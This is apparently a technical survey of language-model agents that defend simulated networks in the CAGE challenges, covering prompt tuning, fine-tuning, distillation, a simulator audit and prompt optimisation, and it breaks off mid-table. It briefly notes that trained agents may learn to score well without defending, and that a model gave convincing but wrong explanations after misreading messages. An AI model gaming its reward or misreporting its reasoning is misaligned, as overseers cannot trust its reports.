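# Prompt tuning, fine-tuning and goal-based planning for language-model agents that defend networks

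## What a network-defending agent does and how it can be improved

Autonomous cyber defence is software that chooses and carries out responses to an intrusion without a person deciding each step. Most organisations still rely on security operators, who read alerts, work out what the attacker has reached and follow playbooks (predefined rules for particular kinds of incident). *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) cites an average of 73 days to respond to an incident and recover from it. Researchers have mostly tried to automate this work with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error inside a simulated network. More recently they have turned to language models, which have learned about security from their training text and can read raw logs.

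A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads observations, chooses actions and receives their results. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the first study of such agents in a simulator where several defenders share one network. The agents did worse than defenders trained by reinforcement learning and took about a hundred times as long. Castro and colleagues identified model tuning, prompt tuning and goal-based planning as the directions to pursue.

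### A small intrusion

Suppose an office worker opens a phishing email and an attacker gains access to the worker's laptop. The attacker wants to reach a server and stop its service. *CAGE Challenge 4*, a competition scenario from a defence-research partnership called The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), sets how long each move takes, in units called ticks. Finding the other machines takes one tick. A loud probe of a server's services takes one tick and has a 75 per cent chance of raising an alert, while a quiet probe takes three ticks and has a 25 per cent chance. Exploiting a service takes four ticks and may fail, gaining administrator rights takes two, and stopping the service takes two more. An attacker whose first exploit works therefore needs ten ticks with the loud probe and twelve with the quiet one.

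The defender sees none of this directly. What arrives is a list of suspicious connections and processes, and ordinary users put entries on it too, because each piece of normal work has a 1 per cent chance of looking malicious. With fifty people working at every tick, that makes a false alert about every second tick, while three quiet probes in four raise no alert at all. The defender has these main responses:

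| Action | Effect | Ticks | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Inspects the files behind recent alerts on one host | 2 | No direct penalty |
| Remove | Stops the processes that monitoring has flagged on a host | 3 | No direct penalty |
| Restore | Returns a host to a known good state | 5 | The host's user cannot work in the meantime |
| Block traffic | Cuts the connection between two zones of the network | 1 | Users cannot reach services on the other side |
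| Place a decoy | Sets up a fake service, so that any visit to it gives the attacker away | 2 | None, since users never visit decoys |

An agent cannot cancel an action once it has begun. Analysing the laptop and then restoring it takes seven of the attacker's ten ticks. The defender's score also depends largely on whether users can work. In an operational zone, a user's failed attempt at work loses the defender one point in quiet periods and ten while that zone's mission is running, the same penalty as when the attacker stops a service there. Restoring a healthy machine during a mission can therefore lose as many points as the intrusion.

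*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier CAGE Challenge 2, in which Remove, the gentler response, works only while the attacker lacks administrator rights on the host. After that, only Restore works, so the agent has to guess how far the attacker has got when choosing between them.

### Deciding without seeing the true state

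The true state of a network includes every process, file and account on every machine, as well as the attacker's position. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a set of guidelines drawn from a workshop of 25 specialists, that a single workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of this data. No defender could process all of it, and attackers try to hide the part that matters most. The defender therefore works from a summary that includes alerts for harmless activity and misses some harmful activity.

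The usual mathematical description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven parts, written (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

- S is the set of states: which hosts the attacker controls, with what rights, and what the defender has changed so far.
- A is the set of actions open to the defender.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ after action a. The behaviour of the attacker and of ordinary users is part of P.
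- R is the reward, a number that the defender receives after each step.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of observation o given the state and the action.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, π, is a rule for picking actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return from step t onwards is

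Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Observations lack that property, since the same alert can come from a careless user or an intruder, and what happened ten minutes ago may show which. An ideal defender would therefore weigh its whole history of observations and actions, but designers usually build defenders that use less information. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) give their defender a fading record of past alerts to react to.

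A designer must specify the goal of defence in the reward. In CAGE Challenge 2, according to Kiely and colleagues, the defender loses 0.1 points at each step for every user machine on which the attacker has administrator rights (apart from the one where the intrusion began), 1 point for every such server, 1 point for using Restore, and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring a server therefore loses as many points as leaving the attacker in control of it for one step. Restoring a user machine makes up for its penalty only after ten steps, unless the attacker would have used the machine to go further. A policy trained on this reward learns these trade-offs, even if the network's owner would disagree with them.

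### Trained policies

A trained policy is a small neural network that maps observations to actions. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) used one with 64,910 parameters in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whereas even a modest language model has billions. At the start of training, the policy chooses actions more or less at random. It plays through an episode, and the simulator returns a reward at each step. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely, and the policy plays another episode. The most common learning algorithm in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

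All this happens in a simulator because the method learns from its own mistakes, which would take down real machines on a working network. Simulators are also fast. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which one episode on a network of virtual machines lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so a million episodes would take years.

Results in the simulator are good. On CAGE Challenge 2, where a perfect score is zero, Wolk and colleagues list a total of about −2,016 for a defender that acts at random and −95 for the organisers' PPO baseline. Their best entry, which takes a vote among many PPO networks, scored −57 and took about 28 milliseconds per decision.

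This skill does not transfer well, though. Each position in the policy's input stands for one property of one particular host, so the policy learns how to defend that host rather than servers in general. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers and left the attack paths alone, their best entry's score fell from −57 to −172. Adding new attack paths, which they think is a more likely change in practice, made its score about 25 per cent worse. They also tried an unfamiliar attacker that wastes turns by attacking machines it already holds. Simple untrained defenders did better against this weaker attacker, as one would expect, but five of the six trained ones did worse, by 11 to 65 per cent. Most of those losses were only about seven points, and the trained defenders still beat the simple ones easily.

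Part of the trouble comes from the input format, and other designs tie the agent less closely to one network. Dudman (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, adds extensions to a PPO agent so that it can defend networks of different size and layout without retraining. Graph-based designs describe a network by its hosts and the links between them instead of using a fixed list. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a defender that can handle unfamiliar networks and attackers that behave in new ways. New attacker capabilities are a separate problem, which *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) addresses by training new simulated attackers and then adapting the defender to them. This works but requires another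 round of training each time.

### The agent loop and three ways to improve it

A language model can start making decisions without first being trained in a simulator. A program describes the network to the model in text and converts its replies into actions. In the agents that Castro and colleagues built, each step begins with a short written observation: the agent's name, the phase of the mission, its last action and whether that succeeded, messages from the other defenders, and a list of suspicious events. The program sends this to the model with fixed instructions that describe the task, define the actions and specify the format of the reply. The model replies with an action and a reason for it, and the program carries out the action. If the program cannot parse the reply, the agent does nothing for that step. The model in this design has no memory beyond what the program includes in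 the next message.

When the model is frozen, meaning used exactly as its developer released it, the prompt is the easiest thing to change. Wording can matter a great deal. Before Castro and colleagues defined Remove in their instructions, the model took it to mean disconnecting the host. Tholl and colleagues rewrote the whole prompt for an 8-billion-parameter security model in a modified CAGE Challenge 2, adding a fixed sequence of considerations such as how critical a host is and how suspicious its activity looks. The average reward rose by about 35 per cent, to roughly 70, without any change to the weights. They revised the prompt by hand until the score improved and measured the result in the same simulator, so some of the gain may be specific to that simulator. In prompt optimisation proper, a program searches for better wording.

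Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each word of a correct answer more probable. Hammar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on 68,000 examples, each pairing an incident and an instruction with a correct answer and the reasoning behind it. The method needs many trustworthy answers and a model whose weights the trainer can change.

An agent that plans explicitly sets a goal or predicts consequences before it chooses an action. In goal-based planning, the agent chooses actions to serve a goal. Doppalapudi and colleagues divide their agent into a planner, which picks the part of the network to defend and keeps that choice for five steps, and an executor, which at each step isolates a host there, places a decoy or does nothing. In lookahead planning, the agent predicts the consequences of several candidate actions and takes the one with the best predicted result,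 which requires extra calls to the model before each decision. The three approaches can also be combined. For example, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, add lookahead planning to a fine-tuned model.

### Six stages of incident response

Stopping the attacker is only part of the work. Hammar and colleagues divide incident response into six stages and treat each as either complete or not, so that six yes-or-no values describe the progress of a recovery. Their example of a server with ransomware, software that encrypts files and demands payment, runs through all six:

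| Stage | Complete when | In the ransomware case |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attack can no longer spread | Unplug the server and block traffic to the attacker's machine |
| Assessment | The defender knows the scope and severity | Search network traffic for other machines contacting the same address |
| Preservation | Forensic evidence is safe | Copy the server's disk bit for bit |
| Eviction | The attacker has no access and no malicious code remains | Wipe the disk |
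| Hardening | The same attack would fail next time | Replace the obsolete Windows XP |
| Restoration | Services run and users have access again | Recover the data from a backup and reconnect the server |

The order of the stages can matter, since wiping a disk before copying it permanently destroys the evidence. Some actions complete two stages at once. In a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, a suitable filter both contains the attack and evicts the attacker. Other actions complete no stage, and Hammar and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it looks plausible but doesn't change the expected time to recovery. The simulators cover fewer stages. CAGE Challenge 4, for example, has no action for preserving evidence or for patching the weakness that let the attacker in.

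### What "reliable" means for a defender

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten but fails unpredictably the tenth may be a useful assistant and still be unfit to work alone. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little.

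To be reliable, a network-defending agent must first make the right decisions, and the simulator's score only partly measures whether it does. Hicks and colleagues advise checking which hosts the attacker reached and where the defender acted, as well as the average reward, because an agent with a high score may only have learned to score well, not to defend the network.

An evaluation should count harmful decisions separately, because averages track them poorly. The simulator that Doppalapudi and colleagues use deducts 10 points for isolating a clean host, the same penalty as for letting the attacker move to another machine. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring the whole course of a task as well as its result. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score because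 99 harmless runs would hide one disastrous one.

How quickly an agent must respond depends on the attack. Hammar and colleagues note that a delay of a few minutes can let ransomware encrypt systems or spread. The model's own delay matters less when the response itself is slow. Gao and colleagues put a system scan with configuration changes at around half an hour, so a few seconds of model time add little to the total. Isolating a host takes only seconds, so the same delay is noticeable.

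An agent is consistent if the same evidence leads it to the same outcome on every run. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so consistency is worth little unless the agent's decisions are also right. They found that all the models had low outcome consistency.

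Finally, robustness means continuing to perform well when conditions change. The models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The tests did not include deliberate attacks. A network-defending agent has to work on unfamiliar networks and against unfamiliar attackers, and Wolk and colleagues point out that attackers may target the agent itself.

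## Untuned language models in the CAGE 4 simulator

Castro and colleagues gave frozen language models a general prompt and had them defend the network in CAGE Challenge 4. They published the results in May 2025, and the models they used are now several generations old. The study still matters because it shows how such agents behaved without model tuning, prompt search or a planning step.

### The simulated network

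TTCP released the challenge in February 2024. It runs in a simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). In the story behind the scenario, a country patrols its border with drones, and a rival state attacks the base that coordinates them. Five defenders protect the base:

| Part of the network | Zones | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network A | Restricted, operational | One for each zone |
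| Deployed network B | Restricted, operational | One for each zone |
| Headquarters | Public access, admin, office | One for all three |
| Contractor network | Drone control | None |

Each episode has a new network, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in every zone. The attacker starts on a random machine in the contractor network, which has no defender. The defenders can therefore remove the attacker from the other zones but can never end the intrusion. The attacker gains new footholds when users open phishing emails or connect to a service it has already compromised.

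An episode lasts 500 steps and has three phases. In the first, every zone has the same low priority. In the second, a mission begins in network A, and new connection rules apply. Operational zone A should have no link to any other zone, and restricted zone A should connect only to headquarters. In the third, the mission moves to network B, where equivalent rules apply. The defenders receive the new rules automatically and can open or close firewalls to follow them.

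Every machine has a simulated user who either works locally or tries to reach a service elsewhere. The defenders share one score, which starts at zero and can only go down. They lose points when a user's work fails, when a service is stopped, and when a user connects to a compromised service. At headquarters, for instance, they lose one point for each failed piece of work and three for each stopped service. They gain nothing for finding or removing the attacker, and an intruder who holds administrator rights but leaves the services running lowers the score only a little.

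### From numbers to text

CybORG gives each defender its observations as numbers, which suits a neural network trained in the simulator. For every machine, one number marks a suspicious process and another marks a suspicious connection. Other numbers give the mission phase, the state of the firewalls and the messages from other defenders. Castro and colleagues wrote a program that turns these numbers into the short written observation described earlier. One line of that observation gives the status of the defender's last action as successful, failed, unknown or still in progress.

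Each defender sees only its own part of the network and can send the others eight bits per step. TTCP left the meaning of the bits to the entrants. Castro and colleagues defined them as follows:

| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Bit j is 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from defender j's network |
| 5 and 6 | The worst compromise in the sender's own network: 00 for none, 01 for a scan or remote exploit, 10 for an attacker with user rights, 11 for one with administrator rights |
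| 7 | 1 if the sender is waiting for an action to finish |

Suppose defender 2 sends 00001101. The bits are numbered from 0, and bit 4 is 1, so defender 2 has seen an attack coming from the headquarters network, which belongs to defender 4. The next two bits, 10, indicate an attacker with user rights in defender 2's own zone, and the last bit means defender 2 is busy. The language model received these messages as rows of ones and zeros and had to work out the position of each bit itself.

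The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert defending a network, gave instructions about actions and replies, and included some example answers. Castro and colleagues chose this layout after a small comparison of prompt styles. They wanted to see how a model would reason about a realistic incident, so they never mentioned a game, a simulation or a reward. The prompt also left out how points were lost, how many steps an action took, how the attacker behaved, and any rules about what to do in which situation.

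They also left out two actions, Monitor and Sleep. Monitor runs automatically at every step, so choosing it has no effect. They omitted Sleep, which does nothing for a step, to keep the agent active. As a result, the model had to choose a new action at every step, even while its last one was still running.

### Scores and running times

The trained policy in the comparison was KEEP, from the team Cybermonic. KEEP represents the network as a graph of machines, files, routers and ports, and learns with a variant of PPO. Castro and colleagues retrained it to use their message format. It was the only openly available entry on the competition's leaderboard at the time.

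They then compared four line-ups: no active defenders, five copies of KEEP, five language-model agents, and a mixed team with one language model at headquarters and KEEP in the other four places. The attackers were the simulator's default and four variants: one scans loudly, one scans quietly, one concentrates on stopping services and one concentrates on degrading them. Each condition ran for two episodes of 500 steps.

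The mixed team served to compare models. OpenAI's o3-mini lost the fewest points but was the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had the worst score of the three from that company and was the fastest of all four. Castro and colleagues judged it the best compromise and used it for the team made up entirely of language models. The main result therefore compares KEEP with one of the weaker models in the study:

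| | Five copies of KEEP | Five GPT-4o-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward across attackers | −493 | −2,547.2 |
| Standard deviation | 95.9 | 498.8 |
| Average length of an experiment | 45.2 seconds | 4,704.6 seconds |

The GPT-4o-mini team lost about five times as many points as KEEP and took 104 times as long. These times exclude KEEP's training, which is slow, and the work of writing the prompt. If an experiment means both episodes together, the GPT-4o-mini team needed about 4.7 seconds per step, or a little under one second for each of its five decisions. TTCP's competition allows three hours for 100 episodes. On the same reading, the GPT-4o-mini team would need about 65 hours to run them, and KEEP would need less than 40 minutes.

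Against the attacker that concentrates on stopping services, the language models scored worse than no defenders at all. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the reward. This attacker gains high privileges and then disrupts only a few machines, so an undefended network loses few points even though the attacker controls important parts of it. That explains why the undefended network scored well, but not why the language models scored lower. A defender can lose points by blocking and restoring, and the language models may have lost points this way. However, Castro and colleagues examined the individual actions of only one language-model agent, an o3-mini agent facing the default attacker.

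Later studies got better results. Doppalapudi and colleagues found in October 2026 that a frozen 70-billion-parameter model beat trained policies in another simulator, Cyberwheel. Tholl and colleagues prompted the 8-billion-parameter security model more carefully, and it also beat a PPO baseline in a modified CAGE Challenge 2. A large model is therefore not always necessary, at least in a smaller scenario with a single defender. Neither study reran the CAGE 4 comparison, so they do not show how much of that gap a current model would close.

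### How the model chose its actions

Castro and colleagues recorded the reason that the o3-mini agent gave for each action in one episode of the mixed team. They converted the 499 reasons into numerical representations of their meaning and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into four groups:

| Reasons | Situation | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | Nothing suspicious has happened | Place a decoy or analyse a machine as a precaution |
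| 103 | Low-level alerts keep recurring, or another defender has sent a warning | Analyse, or remove processes as a precaution |
| 93 | Attempts to place a decoy or analyse a machine have failed | Analyse to find out why |
| 101 | A decoy is still being set up | Analyse to check that it is working |

Each response sounds reasonable on its own, but in the last two groups, which make up 39 per cent of the episode, the agent was mostly dealing with its own unfinished or failed actions. Some of these actions probably failed because a decoy cannot go on a machine that already runs a real service of the same kind. The agent saw only its last action, so it had little chance of noticing the pattern.

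In a similar episode, KEEP mostly chose Monitor, Sleep and Remove, and appeared to use Restore and firewall blocks as last resorts. The language model, by contrast, prioritised decoys and avoided Restore. Even when it received a report of an attacker with user rights elsewhere in the network, it preferred to place a decoy or analyse a machine. It used Remove and firewall blocks when other defenders reported a possible compromise.

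Castro and colleagues suspect that their prompt steered the model away from Restore and blocking by describing how both actions disrupt users. Avoiding them weakens the defence in a network where the attacker can keep coming back. If the attacker already has administrator rights on a machine, more analysis will not remove the attacker.

The model also made mistakes that Castro and colleagues count as hallucinations. It attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4, misread levels of compromise and security events, and sometimes changed the meaning of an action while explaining its choice. Misattributing a message directs the response at the wrong part of the network, and the model's written explanation will still look convincing to a person who does not check the message bits.

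The researchers considered the comparison unfair, because KEEP had learned from the reward over many episodes while the language model had no information about it. They did not conclude that language models are unsuited to the task. They expect that describing the reward, the length of each action and the attacker's usual behavior would raise the score, but would also make the prompt better suited to the simulator than to a real network. They suggest fine-tuning to reduce the misreadings, although they expect this to slow decisions, and propose guidance based on what trained policies do. They also name goal-based planning as a direction but do not develop it.

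### Language models as teachers

One way to address the speed problem is to use the language model only to train a small policy, which then defends the network alone at its usual speed.

In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a teacher to guide a PPO agent early in its training. To choose the teacher, they wrote 100 questions about CybORG networks with up to 13 machines, selected the correct actions by hand and tested four open models that had been trained on security text. They penalised superfluous words in the answers because a model could otherwise score well by listing every possible action. The teacher's influence faded during training, until the agent learned mainly from the reward. The guided agent earned more than twice as much reward early on as an unguided one and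 reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner.

The same group then found a weakness in this approach. With a better prompt, the teacher itself outscored the trained agents, and as its influence faded, the student's performance fell back to that of an ordinary PPO agent. In July 2026, Tholl and colleagues therefore dropped the reward from the student's training altogether and had it copy the teacher. This is called distillation, and it works in four steps:

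1. A program describes the state of the network in text, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher recommends an action.
2. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero, so the student carries out the recommendation.
3. The program compares the recommendation with what the student would have chosen and adjusts the student's weights.
4. After 240 episodes the teacher drops out, and the student acts alone.

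The adjustment in the third step reduces a loss,

L(θ) = −log π_θ(a_teacher | s)

where θ stands for the student's weights and π_θ(a_teacher | s) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action in state s. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. If it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and the weights change more.

The finished student performed about as well as the teacher, with about 0.0008 per cent as many parameters. Tholl and colleagues ran an ordinary PPO agent for 50,000 episodes to see whether it would catch up. After about 23,000 episodes, its average occasionally rose above the student's but never stayed there.

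Tholl and colleagues also tried seven ways of letting the student learn from the reward after it had copied the teacher, without losing what it had copied. These included lowering the learning rate and withdrawing the teacher more gradually. None produced a student that consistently beat the teacher. They suspect that the simulator rewards a different style of defence from the teacher's. The student can inherit the teacher's mistakes, including its hallucinations, and has no reliable way of correcting them.

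Tholl and colleagues repeated the procedure on nine other networks with 4 to 12 machines. It worked reasonably well on most of them, but the PPO agent overtook the student after about 700 episodes on the seven-machine network and caught up within about 1,250 on four others. They trained a new student for each network, so the tests show that the method can work on other networks but not whether a trained student can defend a network it has never seen.

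Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, published in October, give the language model a smaller role. A PPO agent makes all its own choices and learns from the simulator's reward throughout. The training program records the moments when an attacker has just spread to a new machine. After a warm-up of 20 rounds of training, and then every ten rounds, it sends up to 20 of the worst recent cases to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with no more than three about the same machine. The model recommends a response for each machine, such as Analyse, Remove or Restore. When the PPO agent has chosen a matching action in one of the recorded moments, the program adds a small bonus to the reward:

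r̃ = r + β · w

Here r is the simulator's reward, β is 0.01 and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The recommended action has a weight of 1, and related actions have weights of 0.5 or less. Bad advice can therefore distort a single reward by at most 0.01 points. A round is 2,048 steps, so a training run of 300,000 steps needs only about 13 calls to the language model with one copy of the simulator running.

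Martinez and colleagues tested the method in the first two CAGE challenges against an attacker that heads straight for the operational server and one that wanders through the network. They compared it with plain PPO and with a standard form of reward shaping, which adds rewards according to how threatened the network looks. The table gives mean rewards, with the best of the reward-shaping variants in each case:

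| Challenge and attacker | Steps | *Ask the Expert* | Plain PPO | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | 300,000 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, wandering | 100,000 | −27.9 | −36.8 | −93.8 |
| CAGE 1, wandering | 300,000 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, direct | 100,000 | −61.3 | −89.7 | −88.1 |
| CAGE 2, direct | 300,000 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, wandering | 100,000 | −98.8 | −139.9 | −132.7 |
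| CAGE 2, wandering | 300,000 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The advice helped most early in training. By the end, the lead over plain PPO in CAGE 2 had shrunk to between two and four points, in evaluations of 20 episodes. Two design features make it hard to tell how much the language model contributed. Martinez and colleagues adapted the prompt to each attacker's way of moving, which a defender would not normally know in advance. When an attacker reached a machine that the latest advice did not cover, the program gave the full bonus for restoring it. They did not test this rule without a language model.

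Both methods solve the speed problem but lose much of the benefit of using a language model. The policy that defends the network cannot read an unfamiliar log, explain its decisions or respond to new instructions. Like other trained policies, it may also need retraining when the network changes.

### What a CAGE 4 score measures

In November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski published *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of the simulator. They used KEEP and H-MARL, a hierarchical defender in which a master policy chooses between more specialised ones. These were the only CAGE 4 defenders with public code and weights, though they were not the best entrants, and KEEP had come fifth of 14. Rice and colleagues first confirmed the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34 in their tests, against −193.68 on the leaderboard, and H-MARL averaged −131.34, against −129.53.

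They then found that the simulator discards an action if the defender starts it before the previous one is complete. The simulator reports no error, continues the old action, and logs that the defender slept. TTCP instructs agents to wait until an action is complete before starting another, but the numerical observation it documents does not include whether the defender is busy, so an agent that uses this observation has to count the steps itself.

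The simulator deducts one point each time a defender requests a Restore, even if it discards the request. This deduction does not appear in TTCP's penalty tables. If an agent requests the same Restore at five steps in a row, the simulator accepts the first request, which takes five steps to complete, and discards the other four, so the agent loses five points while restoring one machine.

KEEP and H-MARL both check whether they are busy before acting. Rice and colleagues switched off this check and ran 100 episodes with each defender:

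| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Points lost | Extra Restore charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

The simulator carried out the same H-MARL actions in both versions, so the entire loss came from requests that had no effect on the network. Even with the check on, penalties for Restore make up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's loss and about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so much of H-MARL's lead comes from requesting fewer restores.

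Rice and colleagues cite the language-model agent from the 2025 results as a published case of this problem, because it could see that its last action was still in progress but had no Sleep action to choose. The 101 reasons about analysing a decoy still being set up fit this pattern. The simulator would have discarded any such request, so each one wasted a call to the model. The agent probably lost few points this way, however, because it avoided Restore, the only action with a points penalty. Adding Sleep to the prompt, as Castro and colleagues suggest, might therefore save more time than points.

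KEEP may also have been less passive than it appeared. It cannot choose to sleep, so Rice and colleagues think the 2025 counts came from the simulator's log, which shows a defender as asleep while it is busy with a long action. In their own tests, the KEEP team carried out about 77 restores and 103 removals per episode. Only 45.6 per cent of the restores hit a machine that the attacker held, though this was more than twice the rate expected from random choice. A policy trained on this reward evidently learns to restore on fairly weak evidence, whereas the language model was given a warning about disrupting users.

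KEEP performed steadily against the five attackers in the 2025 study, but it scored −1,115.65, about six times its usual loss, against another attacker built by Rice and colleagues. That attacker gains administrator rights faster and keeps returning to the machines it holds to stop or degrade their services.

The audit also measured how much luck goes into a score. KEEP gives each possible action a probability and then draws one at random. TTCP's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those that KEEP uses for its choices, so the same policy on the same network gets a different score each time. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP several times on the same 100 networks. Repeated runs on one network had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, while differences between the networks accounted for only 21.0. As a share of the total variance, the policy's own random choices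 make up

59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 88.9 per cent

The same figures show how far to trust an average. The standard deviation of a single episode is √(59.4² + 21.0²), or about 63 points. The standard error, which measures how far an average typically strays from its long-run value, is this number divided by the square root of the number of episodes:

- over 100 episodes, 63 / √100 ≈ 6.3 points
- over two episodes, 63 / √2 ≈ 45 points

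An error of 6.3 points is larger than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the leaderboard, so their order could be due to chance if their scores vary as much as KEEP's. The gap between the two teams in the 2025 study was 2,054 points, more than 40 times the error for two episodes, so luck in KEEP's choices cannot explain it. Retraining cannot explain it either, judging by three versions of KEEP that Rice and colleagues trained from scratch, which scored between −190 and −317.

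The error of 45 points applies only to the released version of KEEP against the default attacker. Rice and colleagues audited trained policies and did not run a language model, so nobody has measured how much a GPT-4o-mini team varies between runs. Castro and colleagues report a standard deviation of 498.8 for that team. If that were the spread of single episodes, the standard error of a two-episode mean would be about 350 points, and the gap would still be almost six times that. But an error of that size could easily affect smaller differences, such as the language models' slightly better result against the quiet attacker.

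## Automatic prompt optimisation on security tasks

Before their main experiment, Castro and colleagues compared three prompt styles by hand. The plain style described the task and the format of the reply. The few-shot style added examples of possible correct answers, which led to fewer invalid actions. The role style told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert. They tried each style on three OpenAI models, with one language-model agent among standard CAGE 4 defenders and the default attacker on the other side. The table gives average rewards, so the number closest to zero is the best:

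| Model | Role | Few-shot | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −4,307 | −4,349.5 | −4,620 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3,810 | −3,219 | −2,888 |
| o1-mini | −3,022 | −3,243.5 | −3,890.5 |
| Average of the three | −3,713 | −3,604 | −3,799.5 |

The role prompt did best with GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-mini, but GPT-4o-mini did best with the plain prompt and lost 922 more points with the role prompt. The few-shot prompt had the best average, although it was not the best for any model. Castro and colleagues chose a prompt with both a role and examples. Their description suggests that the role prompt in the table already contained the examples, in which case leaving out the role would have been slightly better on average. Otherwise, the table has no result for the combination they chose. They then built their all-language-model team from GPT-4o-mini, the model whose score the role seemed to lower most.

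Much of this may be due to chance. If these two-episode scores vary as much as the GPT-4o-mini team's, the difference between two entries in the table has a standard error of about 500 points. The 922-point difference would then be suggestive at best, and the differences between the averages, none larger than 196 points, would mean very little.

Definitions mattered as well as style. Without a definition of Remove, the model took it to mean disconnecting a host, and someone had to notice the misunderstanding and write a correction. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program does both.

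### How the search works

The developer first chooses a metric, a rule that turns each result into a number. In alert triage, for instance, a correct verdict could score 1 and a wrong one 0. The developer also collects tasks that the metric can mark and divides them into a training set, a development set (also called a validation set) and a test set. The rest is a loop:

1. The optimiser runs the agent on some training tasks and records what happens.
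2. A language model proposes new instructions, or the optimiser picks new examples to put in the prompt.
3. The optimiser scores the new prompts and keeps the one that does best on the development set.
4. When the search is over, the developer measures that prompt on the test set, which the optimiser has never used.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem in general form. With the weights held fixed, it comes down to finding the prompt

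p* = arg maxₚ E[ μ(Φ(x; p), m) ], using at most B rollouts

where x is a task, m is the information needed to mark it, Φ(x; p) is the agent's output on that task with prompt p, μ is the metric and E is the average over tasks. A rollout is one run of the agent together with its scoring. Since the weights stay the same, the method also works on models that a company offers only as an online service.

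DSPy (Declarative Self-improving Python) is a widely used framework for this. The developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each model call, and the framework builds the prompt. One of its optimisers, MIPROv2, searches for instructions and examples together. First, it runs the program many times and keeps records of the high-scoring runs as examples. A language model then reads the program's code, the data and those records, and drafts many possible instructions. Finally, MIPROv2 tries combinations of instructions and examples on small batches of tasks. It chooses them by Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts which combinations are worth trying next. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, tested the original MIPRO on seven programs with an 8-billion-parameter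 Llama model. It beat the baselines on five of them, by up to 13 per cent in accuracy.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) makes more use of information about failures, such as error messages, which may show how to improve a prompt better than a score of 0 does. It runs the agent on a small batch of tasks, then gives a second language model the current instructions, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the scores, and any text from the scoring program. The second model identifies which instructions led to which failures and rewrites those instructions. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the development set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

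The next rewrite starts from a prompt in that pool, though not necessarily the one with the best average. If one prompt handles phishing alerts best and another handles ransomware best, an optimiser that rewrote only the overall leader would lose whatever made the other prompt better at its task. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one development task, unless another prompt in the pool makes it redundant. It then picks among them at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always rewriting the leader.

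Agrawal and colleagues compared the optimisers on six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following instructions and protecting private information:

| Method | Qwen3 8B, mean score | GPT-4.1 Mini, mean score |
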